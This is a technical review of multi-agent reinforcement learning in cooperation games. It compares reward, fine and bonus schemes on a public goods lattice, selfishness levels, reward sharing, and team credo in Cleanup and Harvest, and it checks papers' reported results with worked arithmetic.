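Yang and colleagues tried seven values of b from 0.5 to 10 and found that larger values moved the switch to lower r. The formula predicts a move from r = 4.88 to r = 2.5 over that range. They chose b = 3 because a very large reward would outweigh the game's own payoffs. At b = 16, for example, agents would gain by contributing at every r above 1, and above b = 20 they would gain even if the contributions were worthless. Yang and colleagues describe the reward as leaving the original game structure unaltered, which is true of the payoffs, but above r = 4.25 the rewards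 the agents learn from no longer form a social dilemma.

### A bonus that vanishes at full cooperation

GCC stands for global cooperation constraint, but GRPO-GCC has no threshold to meet and no multiplier. "Constraint" in its name means a bonus. The algorithm multiplies each cooperator's payoff by

1 + κg(1 − g),

where g is the cooperation rate of the whole population and κ sets the strength of the bonus. Defectors' payoffs stay as they are. Yang and colleagues write κ as ρ, which in their PPO papers is the entropy coefficient.

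The factor g(1 − g) is 0 when nobody cooperates, rises to 0.25 when half the population does, and returns to 0 when everybody does. In the main experiments κ = 1, so the bonus adds at most 25% to a cooperator's payoff.

To find the average margin, suppose that the cooperators are scattered at random. The other members of an agent's five groups then contribute 20g units on average. A defector earns 4rg, and a cooperator earns 4rg + r − 5 before the bonus. The margin is

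r − 5 + κg(1 − g)(4rg + r − 5).

With κ = 1 and half the population cooperating, it is zero at r = 3.57. At r = 3.6 it is negative when fewer than 49% cooperate, positive between 49% and 85%, and negative again above 85%. A population that starts above 49% should therefore settle near 85%, and one that starts below 49% should collapse into defection.

The lower figure is a critical mass like the one in TUC-PPO. The upper figure, a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors, rises to 98% at r = 4.6 and reaches 100% only at r = 5. Universal cooperation cannot be an equilibrium of a single round below r = 5, however large κ is, because the bonus vanishes when everyone cooperates and the margin returns to r − 5.

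Individual runs match these levels closely. In runs that started from the half-and-half layout, cooperation settled at about 85% at r = 3.6, above 90% at r = 4.0 and at about 98% at r = 4.6. The formula predicts 85%, 92% and 98%. When Yang and colleagues raised κ to 10, cooperation exceeded 95% at nearly every r from 3 to 6, and the formula gives 98% at r = 3.

The averages over repeated runs are much lower. If each run ended in either full defection or the predicted mixture, the number of successful runs can be calculated from the reported interval.

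| r | Predicted critical mass | Predicted mixture | 95% interval from 50 runs | Successful runs implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 49% | 85% | 0.05–0.22 | 8 |
| 3.7 | 44% | 87% | 0.12–0.35 | 14 |
| 3.8 | 41% | 89% | 0.18–0.42 | 17 |
| 3.9 | 37% | 91% | 0.27–0.53 | 22 |
| 4.0 | 34% | 92% | 0.41–0.67 | 29 |

These counts reproduce both ends of each interval to within 0.02, which supports the assumption that runs either failed completely or reached the mixture. Given these counts, the demonstrations at r = 3.6 seem unusual. Yang and colleagues show one run from each of three starting layouts, and cooperators ended in the majority in all three. If only 8 runs in 50 succeed, the chance of three successes in three runs is about 0.4%.

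The margin predicts where successful runs end much better than it predicts how many succeed. At r = 4.0, a population that starts with half its agents cooperating is well above the critical mass of 34%, yet about 21 of the 50 runs seem to have failed. Differences between untrained networks could explain some failures, but they can't easily explain why only 8 runs succeeded at r = 3.6, where about half the networks should start above the critical mass.

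The repeated-run figures also have problems. Yang and colleagues write that GRPO-GCC's mean cooperation exceeds 85% beyond r = 4.0, but the midpoints of their intervals are 70% at r = 4.1 and 83% at r = 4.2. They also write that plain GRPO cooperates fully above r = 5 and almost never below it, but their intervals for it run from 15% to 77% at r = 4.8 and from 61% to 92% at r = 5.1. The interval at r = 4.8 is 62 percentage points wide. The usual 95% interval for the mean of 50 cooperation rates cannot be wider than about 28 points, even if half the runs end at 0% and half at 100%. At least some of the plain GRPO intervals are therefore wrong or measure something else, which makes the GRPO-GCC intervals less trustworthy too.

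At r = 3.6, the surviving defectors clustered when the run started from a random layout or from all defectors. Yang and colleagues attribute their survival to the bonus shrinking as cooperation rises. They may cluster because the bonus also depends on an agent's payoff. When 85% of the population cooperates, an agent gains by cooperating only if its payoff as a cooperator, before the bonus, would exceed about 11. The maximum is 13, so nearly all the agents around it must be cooperating. Inside a patch of defectors, an agent's payoff would be too small for the bonus to offset what it loses by cooperating. This explanation does not fit the runs at r = 4.6. The required payoff at the predicted mixture is about 17.6 out of a maximum of 18, which should again favour clusters, but the few remaining defectors were scattered over the lattice.

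Yang and colleagues also say that the bonus prevents collapse into either universal defection or unconditional cooperation. The bonus does rule out universal cooperation as an equilibrium below r = 5, but it does not prevent universal defection, because a population without cooperators receives no bonus.

### A fine for each cooperating neighbour

*LMFPPO-UBP* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and penalises defection. A defector loses p for each of its n cooperating neighbours. Cooperators lose nothing, either from the penalty or from enforcing it. The rule draws on inequity aversion, the dislike of unequal outcomes, and treats defecting among cooperators as a worse offence than defecting among other defectors.

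An agent that switches to cooperation saves pn in fines, so its margin is

r − 5 + pn.

At r = 4.2 and p = 0.5, an agent earns 0.8 less by cooperating than by defecting if it has no cooperating neighbours, 0.2 more if it has two and 1.2 more if it has four. Rewarding cooperators with p per cooperating neighbour would produce the same differences. The fine and TUC-PPO's team utility are therefore closely related, although one is a penalty and the other is mostly a reward.

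Universal cooperation is an equilibrium of a single round when r exceeds 5 − 4p. Universal defection remains an equilibrium whenever r is below 5, because a defector without cooperating neighbours is not fined. No agent is fined when everyone cooperates, so the agents' rewards then equal their actual payoffs. MAPPO-LCR, by contrast, still adds 3.75 to each agent's reward per round at full cooperation when b = 3.

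If half the population cooperates at first, an agent has two cooperating neighbours on average, and the switch should occur at r = 5 − 2p. Yang and colleagues varied p and reported where cooperation took over.

| Fine per cooperating neighbour (p) | Predicted threshold | Observed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| 0.3 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 0.7 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

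A larger fine lowers the threshold, but by less than the formula predicts. The gap between the predicted and observed thresholds is 0.1 for the two smallest fines and 0.3 to 0.5 for the others. The observed thresholds match what the margin would give if agents typically had between 1 and 1.7 cooperating neighbours instead of two.

The gap from the prediction is somewhat smaller in the repeated runs at p = 0.5. The reported intervals match 1 cooperative run out of 50 at r = 4.0, 12 at 4.1, 29 at 4.2 and 47 at 4.3, with each run ending at either 0% or 100% cooperation. The two outcomes are about equally likely near r = 4.2, which is 0.2 above the prediction. Having a range of r where both outcomes occur is also consistent with a stag hunt.

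In one run with r = 4.0 and p = 0.5, cooperation collapsed even though it had passed the critical mass of 50%. The agents were assigned to start as defectors, and early exploration raised cooperation to about 55%, but all of them were defecting within 100 iterations. The margin at 55% is only +0.1, so a small opposing effect could have reversed the direction of learning. It is unclear what that effect was.

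With the strongest fine, p = 1.1, the population cooperated fully at r = 3.0, but cooperation collapsed at r = 3.1 and returned at higher values of r. Yang and colleagues conclude that excessive punishment distorts the payoffs and can trap learning in a poor outcome. If they made one run per setting, chance is a simpler explanation. The critical mass is 45% at r = 3.0 and 43% at r = 3.1, close enough to one half for either outcome to occur. Repeating the runs at these two settings would show which explanation is right.

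The LMF in LMFPPO stands for local mean field, the average action of an agent's four neighbours. Yang and colleagues added this average to the network's inputs. It equals n/4, and the network already receives n, so the average gives the agents no new information. Without the fine, the population still switches at r = 5. At that value, mean cooperation was about 50% with the extra input and 38% with plain PPO, but the intervals overlap.

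### Rewards, fines and the slope of the margin

Research on public institutions explains more generally why these rules lead to different equilibria. Sasaki (2013), in *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation*, analyses an institution that either shares a fixed budget among each group's cooperators as rewards or collects the same amount from its defectors as fines. Groups form at random from a large population, and an agent gets nothing back from its own contribution.

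Suppose groups have five members, contributing costs 1 and the budget is 0.5 per member, or 2.5 per group. A lone defector has to pay the whole 2.5, while five defectors pay 0.5 each. Fines therefore weigh more heavily on each defector as defectors become rare. With x the share of cooperators, the margin is

−1 + 0.5(1 + x + x² + x³ + x⁴),

which is −0.5 when nobody cooperates and +1.5 when everybody does. The critical mass is 52%. With rewards, the order is reversed. A lone cooperator receives the whole 2.5, and five cooperators get 0.5 each, so the margin falls as cooperation spreads. The population settles at 48% cooperation from any mixed starting point.

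Chen, Sasaki and colleagues (2015) found the same contrast in *First carrot, then stick*, using a public goods game where contributors do share in the return on their own contributions. Intermediate rewards led to a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors, while intermediate fines made both full defection and full cooperation stable. Under either scheme, everyone defects when the budget is very small and cooperates when it is very large.

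The lattice methods do not divide a fixed budget, so their outcome depends on how the margin changes as more neighbours cooperate, rather than on whether they use rewards or fines. With TUC-PPO's reward and LMFPPO-UBP's fine, the margin rises as more neighbours cooperate, which creates a stag hunt. MAPPO-LCR's reward raises the margin by the same amount however many neighbours cooperate, and leaves one equilibrium. GRPO-GCC's margin rises and then falls as cooperation spreads, which produces both a critical mass and a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors.

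Chen and colleagues also worked out that the best way to combine the two incentives is to reward cooperators while they are rare and switch to fining defectors once cooperators pass a certain share of the population. That share is 50% if rewards and fines are equally effective. The incentive is then strongest when there is only one cooperator, who receives the whole budget, or only one defector, who is fined the whole budget. GRPO-GCC's multiplier is instead largest at 50% cooperation and has no effect at 0% or 100%, so it can neither start cooperation in a defecting population nor remove the last defectors from a cooperative one.

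### Predicted and observed thresholds

All three later methods switched to cooperation at a higher r than their margins predict, whereas TUC-PPO switched at a lower one. The LMFPPO-UBP result makes it less likely that the TUC-PPO gap arises because agents respond to their neighbours' cooperation, which could let cooperation grow even when the average margin is negative. Agents in LMFPPO-UBP also observe n, and their margin also rises with it, so the same effect should have lowered their threshold below the prediction. Because it did not, a cause specific to TUC-PPO is more likely, such as the way the code calculates the team weight or applies the constraint. The comparison is imperfect because the learning rate that Yang and colleagues report for TUC-PPO is a tenth of the one in LMFPPO-UBP.

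Each threshold in the table below depends on a strength that the designers chose, so the thresholds do not rank the methods. For example, raising b from 3 to 6.4 would lower MAPPO-LCR's predicted threshold to 3.4, the same as TUC-PPO's observed threshold. The predictions assume that half the population cooperates at first, and the observed thresholds are the values at which about half of the 50 runs ended in cooperation.

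| Method | Rule | Equilibria below r = 5 | Predicted switch | Observed switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUC-PPO | mixes in a team utility that only cooperators receive and that grows with n | stag hunt: all defect or all cooperate | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| MAPPO-LCR, b = 3 | pays b/4 for each cooperator in the agent's group, itself included | one at a time: all defect below the switch, all cooperate above it | 4.25 | between 4.3 and 4.4 |
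| GRPO-GCC, κ = 1 | multiplies cooperators' payoffs by 1 + κg(1 − g) | all defect, or most cooperate while some defect | 3.57 | about 4.0 |
| LMFPPO-UBP, p = 0.5 | fines defectors p for each cooperating neighbour | stag hunt: all defect or all cooperate | 4.0 | about 4.2 |

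## How much weight on the team is enough?

If team utility is everyone's summed payoff, a small weight on it can resolve the lattice dilemma. At r = 3.5, an agent that adds 12% of the population's total payoff to its own is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. With any larger percentage it prefers to cooperate, even if everyone else defects. If agents instead give up a share of their own reward, the equivalent share ranges from 30% to almost 100%, depending on whom they share with. In some other games, no weight is enough, or a moderate weight makes the outcome worse.

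### The selfishness level

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, give each agent the modified payoff

own payoff + α × everyone's summed payoff,

where α is the welfare weight. A social optimum is an outcome with the highest possible total. The selfishness level of a game is the smallest α at which some social optimum becomes a Nash equilibrium, and any larger α then works too. To find it, take an agent that could gain by leaving the optimum, and divide its gain by the loss in total payoff. The welfare weight has to be at least as large as the highest such ratio.

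On the lattice, universal cooperation is the only social optimum when r is above 1. An agent that defects from it gains 5 − r, and total payoff falls by 5(r − 1). The selfishness level below r = 5 is therefore

(5 − r) / (5(r − 1)),

which is 0.12 at r = 3.5, 0.6 at r = 2 and 3.8 at r = 1.2. It grows without limit as r approaches 1, because a contribution then adds almost nothing to the total.

Apt and Schäfer's formula for the selfishness level of a single public goods group with G members and r below G is (1 − r/G) / (r − 1). When G = 5, this is the lattice formula. Belonging to five groups instead of one does not change the level, because it multiplies both the agent's gain and the total loss by five. Population size does not affect it either.

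The required weight on the team, α, rises with group size. At r = 3.5, it is 0.12 in a group of five, 0.26 in a group of ten and 0.39 in a group of a hundred. A contributor in a larger group gets back less of its own contribution, while the group's total gain stays the same. But α never has to exceed 0.4 at this r, because a contributor can't lose more than the unit it puts in.

The prisoner's dilemma gets easier with more players. In Apt and Schäfer's version, a cooperator pays a cost and gives a fixed benefit to every other player, so the selfishness level is

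cost / (benefit × number of other players − cost).

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, the weight needed on the team is 1 for two players, 1/3 for three and 1/7 for five. It falls because each extra player increases the total benefit a cooperator provides, whereas in the public goods game extra players share the same total benefit.

### Why summed payoff needs no critical mass

With α times total payoff added to an agent's own, its cooperation margin on the lattice is

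r − 5 + 5α(r − 1).

Here, the gain from cooperating does not depend on how many neighbours cooperate. At r = 3.5 and α = 0.2, an agent gains 1.0 by cooperating whether none or all of its neighbours do. Under TUC-PPO, which gives defectors zero team utility, a lone cooperator at the same r loses 0.9 when w = 0.5.

The difference arises because summed payoff includes the 14 units that a contribution at r = 3.5 gives to other agents, even if all of them defect. Above the required α, cooperating is therefore the dominant strategy, and universal defection is no longer an equilibrium. As with MAPPO-LCR's reward, a population that had already learned to defect should then recover, though slowly.

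A large enough MAPPO-LCR reward makes agents contribute even when contributions are worthless, but a welfare term discourages contributing when r falls below 1.

However, summed payoff is a noisy signal to learn from. If each of the 40,000 agents cooperates with probability one half, chance typically moves the total about 1,250 units away from its average at r = 3.5, while one agent's decision moves it by 12.5. A designer could instead sum only the payoffs of the agent and the twelve others its contribution reaches. The agent's decision would still move this smaller sum by 12.5 units, but most of the noise would disappear.

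### A game in which no finite weight is enough

In the tragedy of the commons that Apt and Schäfer analyse, each player takes a fraction of a shared resource and earns

own fraction × (1 − total fraction taken),

or nothing if the total exceeds 1. Total payoff is highest when the players together take exactly half.

Suppose two players take a quarter each. If one takes 0.26 instead, it gains 0.0024 and total payoff falls by 0.0001, so deterring it requires a welfare weight of α = 24. If it takes 0.251, it gains 0.000249 and the total falls by 0.000001, which requires α = 249. Total payoff is flat at its peak, so the harm from a tiny deviation shrinks with the square of its size, while the gain shrinks only in proportion to its size. For any welfare weight, a small enough deviation therefore still benefits the player, which is why Apt and Schäfer give this game an infinite selfishness level.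 The lattice game avoids the problem because an agent either contributes fully or not at all.

An infinite level means that no finite α makes the optimum an equilibrium, but a moderate weight can still bring the players close to it. At α = 0, the two players have an equilibrium in which they take two thirds of the resource between them and earn 89% of the best possible total. At α = 1, they take four sevenths and earn 98%.

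### How much reward do agents have to share?

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) sets a stricter standard by requiring cooperation to be dominant. It also looks for real transfers between agents instead of an extra term in each agent's objective. Under the equal reward sharing described earlier, the symmetrical self-interest level is the largest share s of its own reward that each agent can keep such that cooperating is at least as good as defecting, whatever the others do.

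In one prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns a player 1 and cooperating gives the other player 3. If each player keeps three quarters of its reward and gives the other player the rest, a player gains 0.75 × 1 from defecting and 0.25 × 3 from cooperating, which are both 0.75. The most a player can keep without preferring to defect is therefore 3/4 of its reward.

With more players, the share of its reward that each player can keep depends on who benefits from whose cooperation. Willis and colleagues compare two three-player versions. In one, a cooperator's gift of 3 is split between the other two players. In the other, the players form a ring and the whole gift goes to the next player. With equal sharing, each player can keep at most 3/5 in both versions. In the ring, players can keep 3/4 if each transfers only to the player whose cooperation benefits it. With ten players, equal sharing lowers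 the limit to 1/4, while targeted transfers in the ring still allow 3/4.

They find the best targeted transfers with a linear program. It maximizes the smallest share that any agent keeps, on the condition that no agent can gain by defecting against any combination of the others' actions. The number of combinations doubles with each added player, and the solving time roughly triples, from 0.02 seconds for eight players to 86 seconds for seventeen. This rules out a direct calculation for 40,000 agents, but the lattice is regular enough to work out by hand. At r = 3.5, the limits are:

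| Who receives the shared reward | Largest share an agent can keep |
|---|---|
| the four others in one isolated group | 70% |
| the eight nearest agents on the lattice | 48% |
| all 39,999 other agents on the lattice | 0.02% |

In the isolated group and in the lattice-wide scheme, an agent's own reward can count about 9.3 times as much as any other agent's, equivalent to α = 0.12. But with 39,999 others, their small weights add up to nearly all of the agent's reward. A team weight w can be interpreted only if team utility is defined exactly. The same arithmetic shows that, at r = 3.5, w = 0.11 is enough if team utility is the population's summed payoff, but w has to exceed 0.9997 if it is the average payoff.

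Sharing with the eight nearest agents is the most efficient arrangement on the lattice, because each of them gains 1.4 from a contribution, while agents farther away gain half as much or nothing. A contributor gets back 1.4 times the share that agents give away and loses 1.5 times the share they keep. The gain and loss are equal when agents keep 48%.

### Self-interest levels in games with many steps

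No such calculation is possible when agents move around, gather resources and see the results of their choices much later. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis and colleagues estimate the level by training PPO agents. They first train the agents to be selfish, then lower s in steps as training continues. The estimate is the largest s at which total reward is not statistically worse than the best they measured. They start with selfish agents because cooperation that emerges from there is unlikely to depend on a lucky start.

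They ran five random seeds for 9,000 episodes at each step on three games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent tests:

- In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples, which regrow more slowly as a patch empties and never regrow once it is bare.
- In Clean Up, seven agents pick apples that grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river.
- In Externality Mushrooms, five agents choose between mushrooms that reward the eater and mushrooms that reward others.

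In Commons Harvest, average total reward rose from 295 at s = 0.33 to 540 at s = 0.29, and sharing more did not raise it further. The estimated level is therefore between 0.29 and 0.33. In Clean Up, total reward rose from 3,646 at s = 0.33 to 4,173 at 0.29 and 4,613 at 0.25, so the estimate there is between 0.25 and 0.29. One agent in Clean Up cleaned full-time and picked no apples, so its only reward was its share of the others' rewards.

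Commons Harvest requires a welfare weight α between 0.5 and 0.67, and Clean Up requires one between 0.67 and 1. Both requirements are about as high as the lattice game's when r is 2 or slightly lower.

Sharing did not help in Externality Mushrooms. When Willis and colleagues mixed cooperative and selfish policies in different proportions, total reward was highest with one selfish agent, so the game does not meet their definition of a social dilemma. Agents that ate the mutually beneficial mushrooms were generally better off, because eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow. Agents trained with PPO did not learn this when all five trained together from the start, but did when the number of agents grew gradually. A team term is therefore the wrong remedy in some selfish populations, because the agents can be selfish simply from failing to discover what is good for them.

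The estimates are rough. The difference between Clean Up's results at 0.29 and 0.25 has a p-value of 0.06, which counts as significant only because the cut-off was 0.1. At the more common 0.05, the two games would have the same estimate. Each step also continues from the previous one, so agents with a lower s have trained for longer, which may explain some of the improvement.

Preventing selfish behaviour seems to take less sharing than undoing it. In a further test, agents that had learned the game alone, and had never learned to exploit others, also reached cooperation when they kept slightly more than the estimated level, although it took them longer.

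### When an optimal equilibrium is not enough

The selfishness level guarantees only that an optimal equilibrium exists. Apt and Schäfer give the example of a game in which two players each choose A or B, and both get 1 if they both choose A and 0 otherwise. The selfishness level is 0 because both choosing A is already an equilibrium. But both choosing B is also an equilibrium at every α, since neither player can improve anything by switching alone. Apt and Schäfer considered requiring every equilibrium to be optimal, but rejected the idea because the selfishness level would then often be infinite.

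Having several optimal equilibria can also be a problem. Willis and colleagues constructed a three-player game whose total payoff is 7 if exactly two players cooperate, 6 if all three do and 5 if only one does. When each player keeps 3/5 of its reward, all three outcomes with a single defector become equilibria, but the players have no basis for choosing which of them should defect. The dilemma is solved by Apt and Schäfer's criterion, yet independent learners could still miss all three optima. The players can fix this by agreeing in advance who will defect and using unequal transfers to make that outcome dominant, but each then keeps only 3/11 of its own reward.

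Concern for the total can even keep players in a bad equilibrium. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, give an example in which players choose between two facilities and split the cost of the one they use. Suppose ten players all use a facility that costs 19, although another costs 1. A selfish player would switch, paying 1 instead of 1.9. A player with α = 1 adds the total cost to its own, and switching would raise the total from 19 to 20 because the group would then pay for both facilities. The player's combined cost would rise from 20.9 to 21, so it stays, even though everyone would pay far less if all ten moved.

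Chen and colleagues also study congestion games in which delays rise linearly with the number of users. When players are selfish, total delay in the worst equilibrium can be 2.5 times the optimum, and this figure rises to 3 as they become fully altruistic. Over the same range, the upper limit on total delay in the best equilibrium falls from twice the optimum to the optimum itself. More altruism can therefore improve the best equilibrium while making the worst one worse.

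### How altruistic drivers can lengthen everyone's journey

Harm can also arise when only part of the population is altruistic. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, constructs a case with three parallel roads. For linear delays and a population that is half altruistic, the roads are:

- road A, which always takes 2 hours;
- road B, which takes 2x hours, where x is the fraction of all drivers who use it;
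- road C, which always takes 1 hour but is closed to half the drivers.

If everyone is selfish, the drivers who cannot use C take B and the others take C. All journeys last 1 hour.

Now suppose the drivers who cannot use C become altruistic and count the delay they cause others as their own. Road B still takes each of them 1 hour, but using it also adds 1 hour in total to other people's journeys. An altruist therefore counts B as 2 hours, the same as A, and all of them may move to A to relieve the congestion. Selfish drivers from C then fill the space on B until it takes 1 hour again. The altruists now take 2 hours, nobody else arrives earlier, and the average journey has grown from 1 hour to 1.5.

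The altruists in this example are indifferent between A and B, so they could also have stayed on B. But the harm does not depend on this indifference. If road A takes 1.9 hours, they move to it in the only equilibrium, and the average journey takes 1.45 hours.

Brown proved that 50% is the largest possible increase with linear delays on any network built by joining roads end to end or side by side. The potential harm is greatest when half the traffic is altruistic and disappears as the altruistic share approaches 0 or 1. If all drivers are altruistic, their equilibrium is optimal. Restricted access also matters, since earlier work cited by Brown shows that altruists never increase congestion on parallel roads open to everyone. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, look for general conditions under which altruists are certain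 to help. When each driver is large enough to affect the traffic alone, altruists can also change whether a stable pattern of routes exists, according to *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* (2008).

This kind of harm can't occur within a single round of the lattice game. If only some agents have a welfare weight above 0.12 at r = 3.5, each of them raises total payoff by 12.5 when it cooperates. The selfish agents would lose 1.5 by cooperating whatever the altruists do, so they still defect. On the roads, the selfish drivers' best choice depended on where the altruists went, and the selfish drivers' response cancelled the benefit.

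## Does a larger team term help in games that unfold over time?

A larger team term helps up to a point. In the river-cleaning game Cleanup, six PPO agents that shared all their rewards earned less than agents that also kept a small stake in their own. The theory of one-shot games does not explain this, since any welfare weight above the selfishness level is enough and full sharing gives every agent the same goal. The difficulty is in learning, because as agents share more, each one's reward depends more on what the others do, which makes it harder to learn what its own actions achieve.

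### Cleanup and Harvest

Cleanup and Harvest are sequential social dilemmas, in which agents cooperate or defect through a long series of movements instead of one choice. The games in which Willis and colleagues estimated self-interest levels include versions of both. The agents move around a small grid, usually for 1,000 steps per episode. Each agent sees only the cells near it and gets 1 point for every apple it picks.

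In Cleanup, the river slowly fills with pollution. Apples in the orchard beside it grow more slowly as pollution rises, and stop growing above a certain level. An agent can remove pollution with a short-range beam but gets no reward for doing so.

In Harvest, how fast an apple regrows depends on the number of unpicked apples within three cells. An agent that picks the last apple in a patch gets 1 point immediately but destroys the patch for everyone. In many versions of both games, an agent can give up 1 point to make another agent lose 50. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes a version of Harvest in which a beam removes its target from play for a while. Selfish learners in that version eventually keep the apples growing by shooting their rivals, so agents can reach a high total in Harvest without learning restraint.

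These games differ from the lattice game in several ways that matter for a team term. A lattice agent cooperates by choosing one of two actions. A Cleanup agent has to reach the river, turn toward the pollution and fire at it, which an untrained agent does only by accident. Lattice agents get their returns from the pots in the same round, but a clean river produces apples later, and other agents may pick them. If agents share rewards, an agent that receives a sixth of a point also cannot directly tell whose apple or whose cleaning it came from.

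The best outcome is also harder to describe. On the lattice, every contribution raises the total when r is above 1, but in Cleanup one more cleaner can lower it, because the river may already be clean enough and the orchard loses a picker. Even agents with identical goals have to divide up the work. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), in which language models write programs to control the agents, similarly describes the dilemma as becoming a problem of coordination and scheduling once the programs directly optimize the group's welfare.

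### How sharing first helps and then hinders

*Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) uses a game with two places to show how teams affect credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions led to which rewards. Visiting the first place makes a reward available at the second. Once an agent collects that reward, someone has to visit the first place again to restore it. An agent on its own gets 0 each time it visits the first place, but an agent in a team gets a share if a teammate is collecting a reward at that moment, which is more likely in a larger team. Radke and colleagues proved that in some games a larger team therefore makes it more likely that useful actions that give no reward themselves coincide with a reward.

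The coincidence solves only part of the problem. The teammate would have received that step's reward whatever the agent did, so the reward makes cleaning look no worse than standing idle. To learn that cleaning is better, the agent still has to connect it with the apples that grow afterwards.

Larger teams make this connection harder to find. Suppose each agent picks an apple with probability 0.3 at each step, independently of the others, and the team shares its rewards equally. In a team of two, an agent's own apple raises its reward by 0.5, while random variation in its partner's picking typically changes it by 0.23. In a team of six, an agent's own apple adds only 0.17, and random variation in the other five agents' picking typically changes the reward by the same amount. The number of samples an agent needs to detect its own effect grows in proportion to its number of teammates, so it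 needs five times as many in a team of six as in a team of two. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant would not help, because the noise would grow by the same factor.

Radke and colleagues describe this in terms of information. They compare the distribution of returns after a particular action with the distribution over all actions in the same state. If the two hardly differ on average, or if the difference is nearly the same for every state and action, they class the game as too sparse in information for agents to learn from. Sharing can make a game too sparse in this sense even if a single agent could easily learn it.

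### Teams and credo

In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) tested team size directly by training six PPO agents in Cleanup. They ran eight trials for each of four arrangements: one team of six, two teams of three, three teams of two, and six separate agents. Teammates shared their rewards equally. The teams of three and the teams of two both earned more than the team of six, and the separate agents did badly. In the most common result for the team of six, four agents cleaned and two picked apples. With the smaller teams, the six agents tended towards two cleaners and four pickers, which produced more apples. In the example they show of separate agents, one cleaned and the other five relied on its cleaning.

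A year later, *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2023) let agents share rewards partially. Each agent learns from a weighted sum of its own reward, its team's average reward and the whole population's average reward. The three weights add up to 1 and are called the agent's credo. The experiments again used three teams of two in Cleanup, gave all six agents the same credo, and covered all 21 combinations of weights in steps of 0.2, with eight seeds each. Four of the combinations show the pattern.

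| Weight on self | Weight on team of two | Weight on all six | Mean reward per agent | Typical division of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230.3 | four cleaners, two pickers |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 305.5 | two cleaners, four pickers |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 249.8 | fewer than two full-time cleaners |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299.4 | two cleaners, four pickers |

Moving a fifth of the weight from the population to the agent itself raised the reward by 33%, but fully selfish agents did worst. High weight on the team of two also worked well, with or without a little self-interest, because two of the three teams usually split into one cleaner and one picker.

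Radke and colleagues attribute the weakness of full sharing to a local optimum. Each cleaner already receives a good reward from the two pickers' apples, so it has little reason to try picking unless it has a small stake in its own apples. Under full sharing, each apple is worth 1/6 of a point to an agent, whoever picks it. With a weight of 0.2 on its own reward and 0.8 on the team's, an agent's own apple is worth 0.33 and another agent's 0.13. The agent's own effect is then 2.5 times larger relative to the noise from the others, so by the same reasoning as before, it needs about a sixth as many samples to detect that effect.

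The division of labour in the table comes from single runs chosen as typical. The four pickers in those runs collected about 600 apples each, which would give a mean of 400 per agent, well above the average of 305.5. Agents in some of the other runs probably divided the work less well.

Blurred credit may even help cooperation in other games. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with random pairings, Radke and colleagues divided 25 agents into five teams. Cooperating cost 1 point and gave the other player 5. Agents that learned only from their team's average reward cooperated with teammates, as expected, but nearly all of them also learned to cooperate with outsiders, which lowers the team's immediate reward. Radke and colleagues suggest that playing with teammates strongly reinforced cooperation, and that sharing rewards reduced their variance. The agents may also have failed to detect the cost,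 since a loss of 1 point spread over five teammates lowers each one's reward by only 0.2. In their 2022 experiment, agents defected against outsiders when the benefit was 2 and cooperated when it was 5. This result fits both explanations, because a smaller benefit also produces less noise that could obscure the cost.

If the best credo varies between games, agents might be able to learn it themselves. In *Learning to Learn Group Alignment*, Radke and Tilbury (2023) gave each agent a second, slower learner that adjusts the agent's credo weights in steps of 0.2. Six agents in Cleanup started from a poor credo, moved to a better one and earned more reward. These results are preliminary.

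Their rule could also recreate the dilemma in the choice of how much to share. Suppose all six agents share fully, two clean, and four pick 450 apples each, so that everyone receives 300. A picker that moved all its weight to itself would keep its 450, and the other five would fall to 270. The slower learner adjusts the weights to increase its own agent's reward, and this move would do so unless the cleaners responded by cleaning less.

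### Agents with different social preferences

The credo experiments gave all agents the same weights. An earlier study, *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020), examined what happens when they differ. It borrowed the idea of social value orientation from psychology, where it means a person's preferred division of rewards between themselves and others. The reward angle is

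arctan( average reward of the others / own reward ),

which is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it gets the same as the others and 90° if it gets nothing. Each agent has a target angle and learns from its own reward minus a constant times the distance between the actual and target angles.

This term depends only on how the rewards are divided, not on how large they are. An agent with a target of 90° that picks no apples meets its target whether the others average 1 apple or 100. Unlike summed payoff, the term therefore doesn't directly reward an agent for increasing the total.

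McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents with an actor-critic policy-gradient method and drew five at a time to play Cleanup and a version of Harvest with separate patches. All agents in a uniform population had the same target angle, while those in a mixed population had targets that varied around an average with a standard deviation of about 6° to 11°. Equality is 1 if all agents earn the same and 0 if one agent earns everything.

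| Population | Total, Cleanup | Equality, Cleanup | Total, Harvest | Equality, Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | −10 | 0.16 | 588 | 0.90 |
| Uniform, 45° | 1 | 0.54 | 666 | 0.97 |
| Uniform, 90° | 564 | 0.41 | 1,553 | 0.29 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 6 | 0.38 | 764 | 0.95 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 319 | 0.64 | 861 | 0.91 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,939 | 0.87 | 1,168 | 0.76 |

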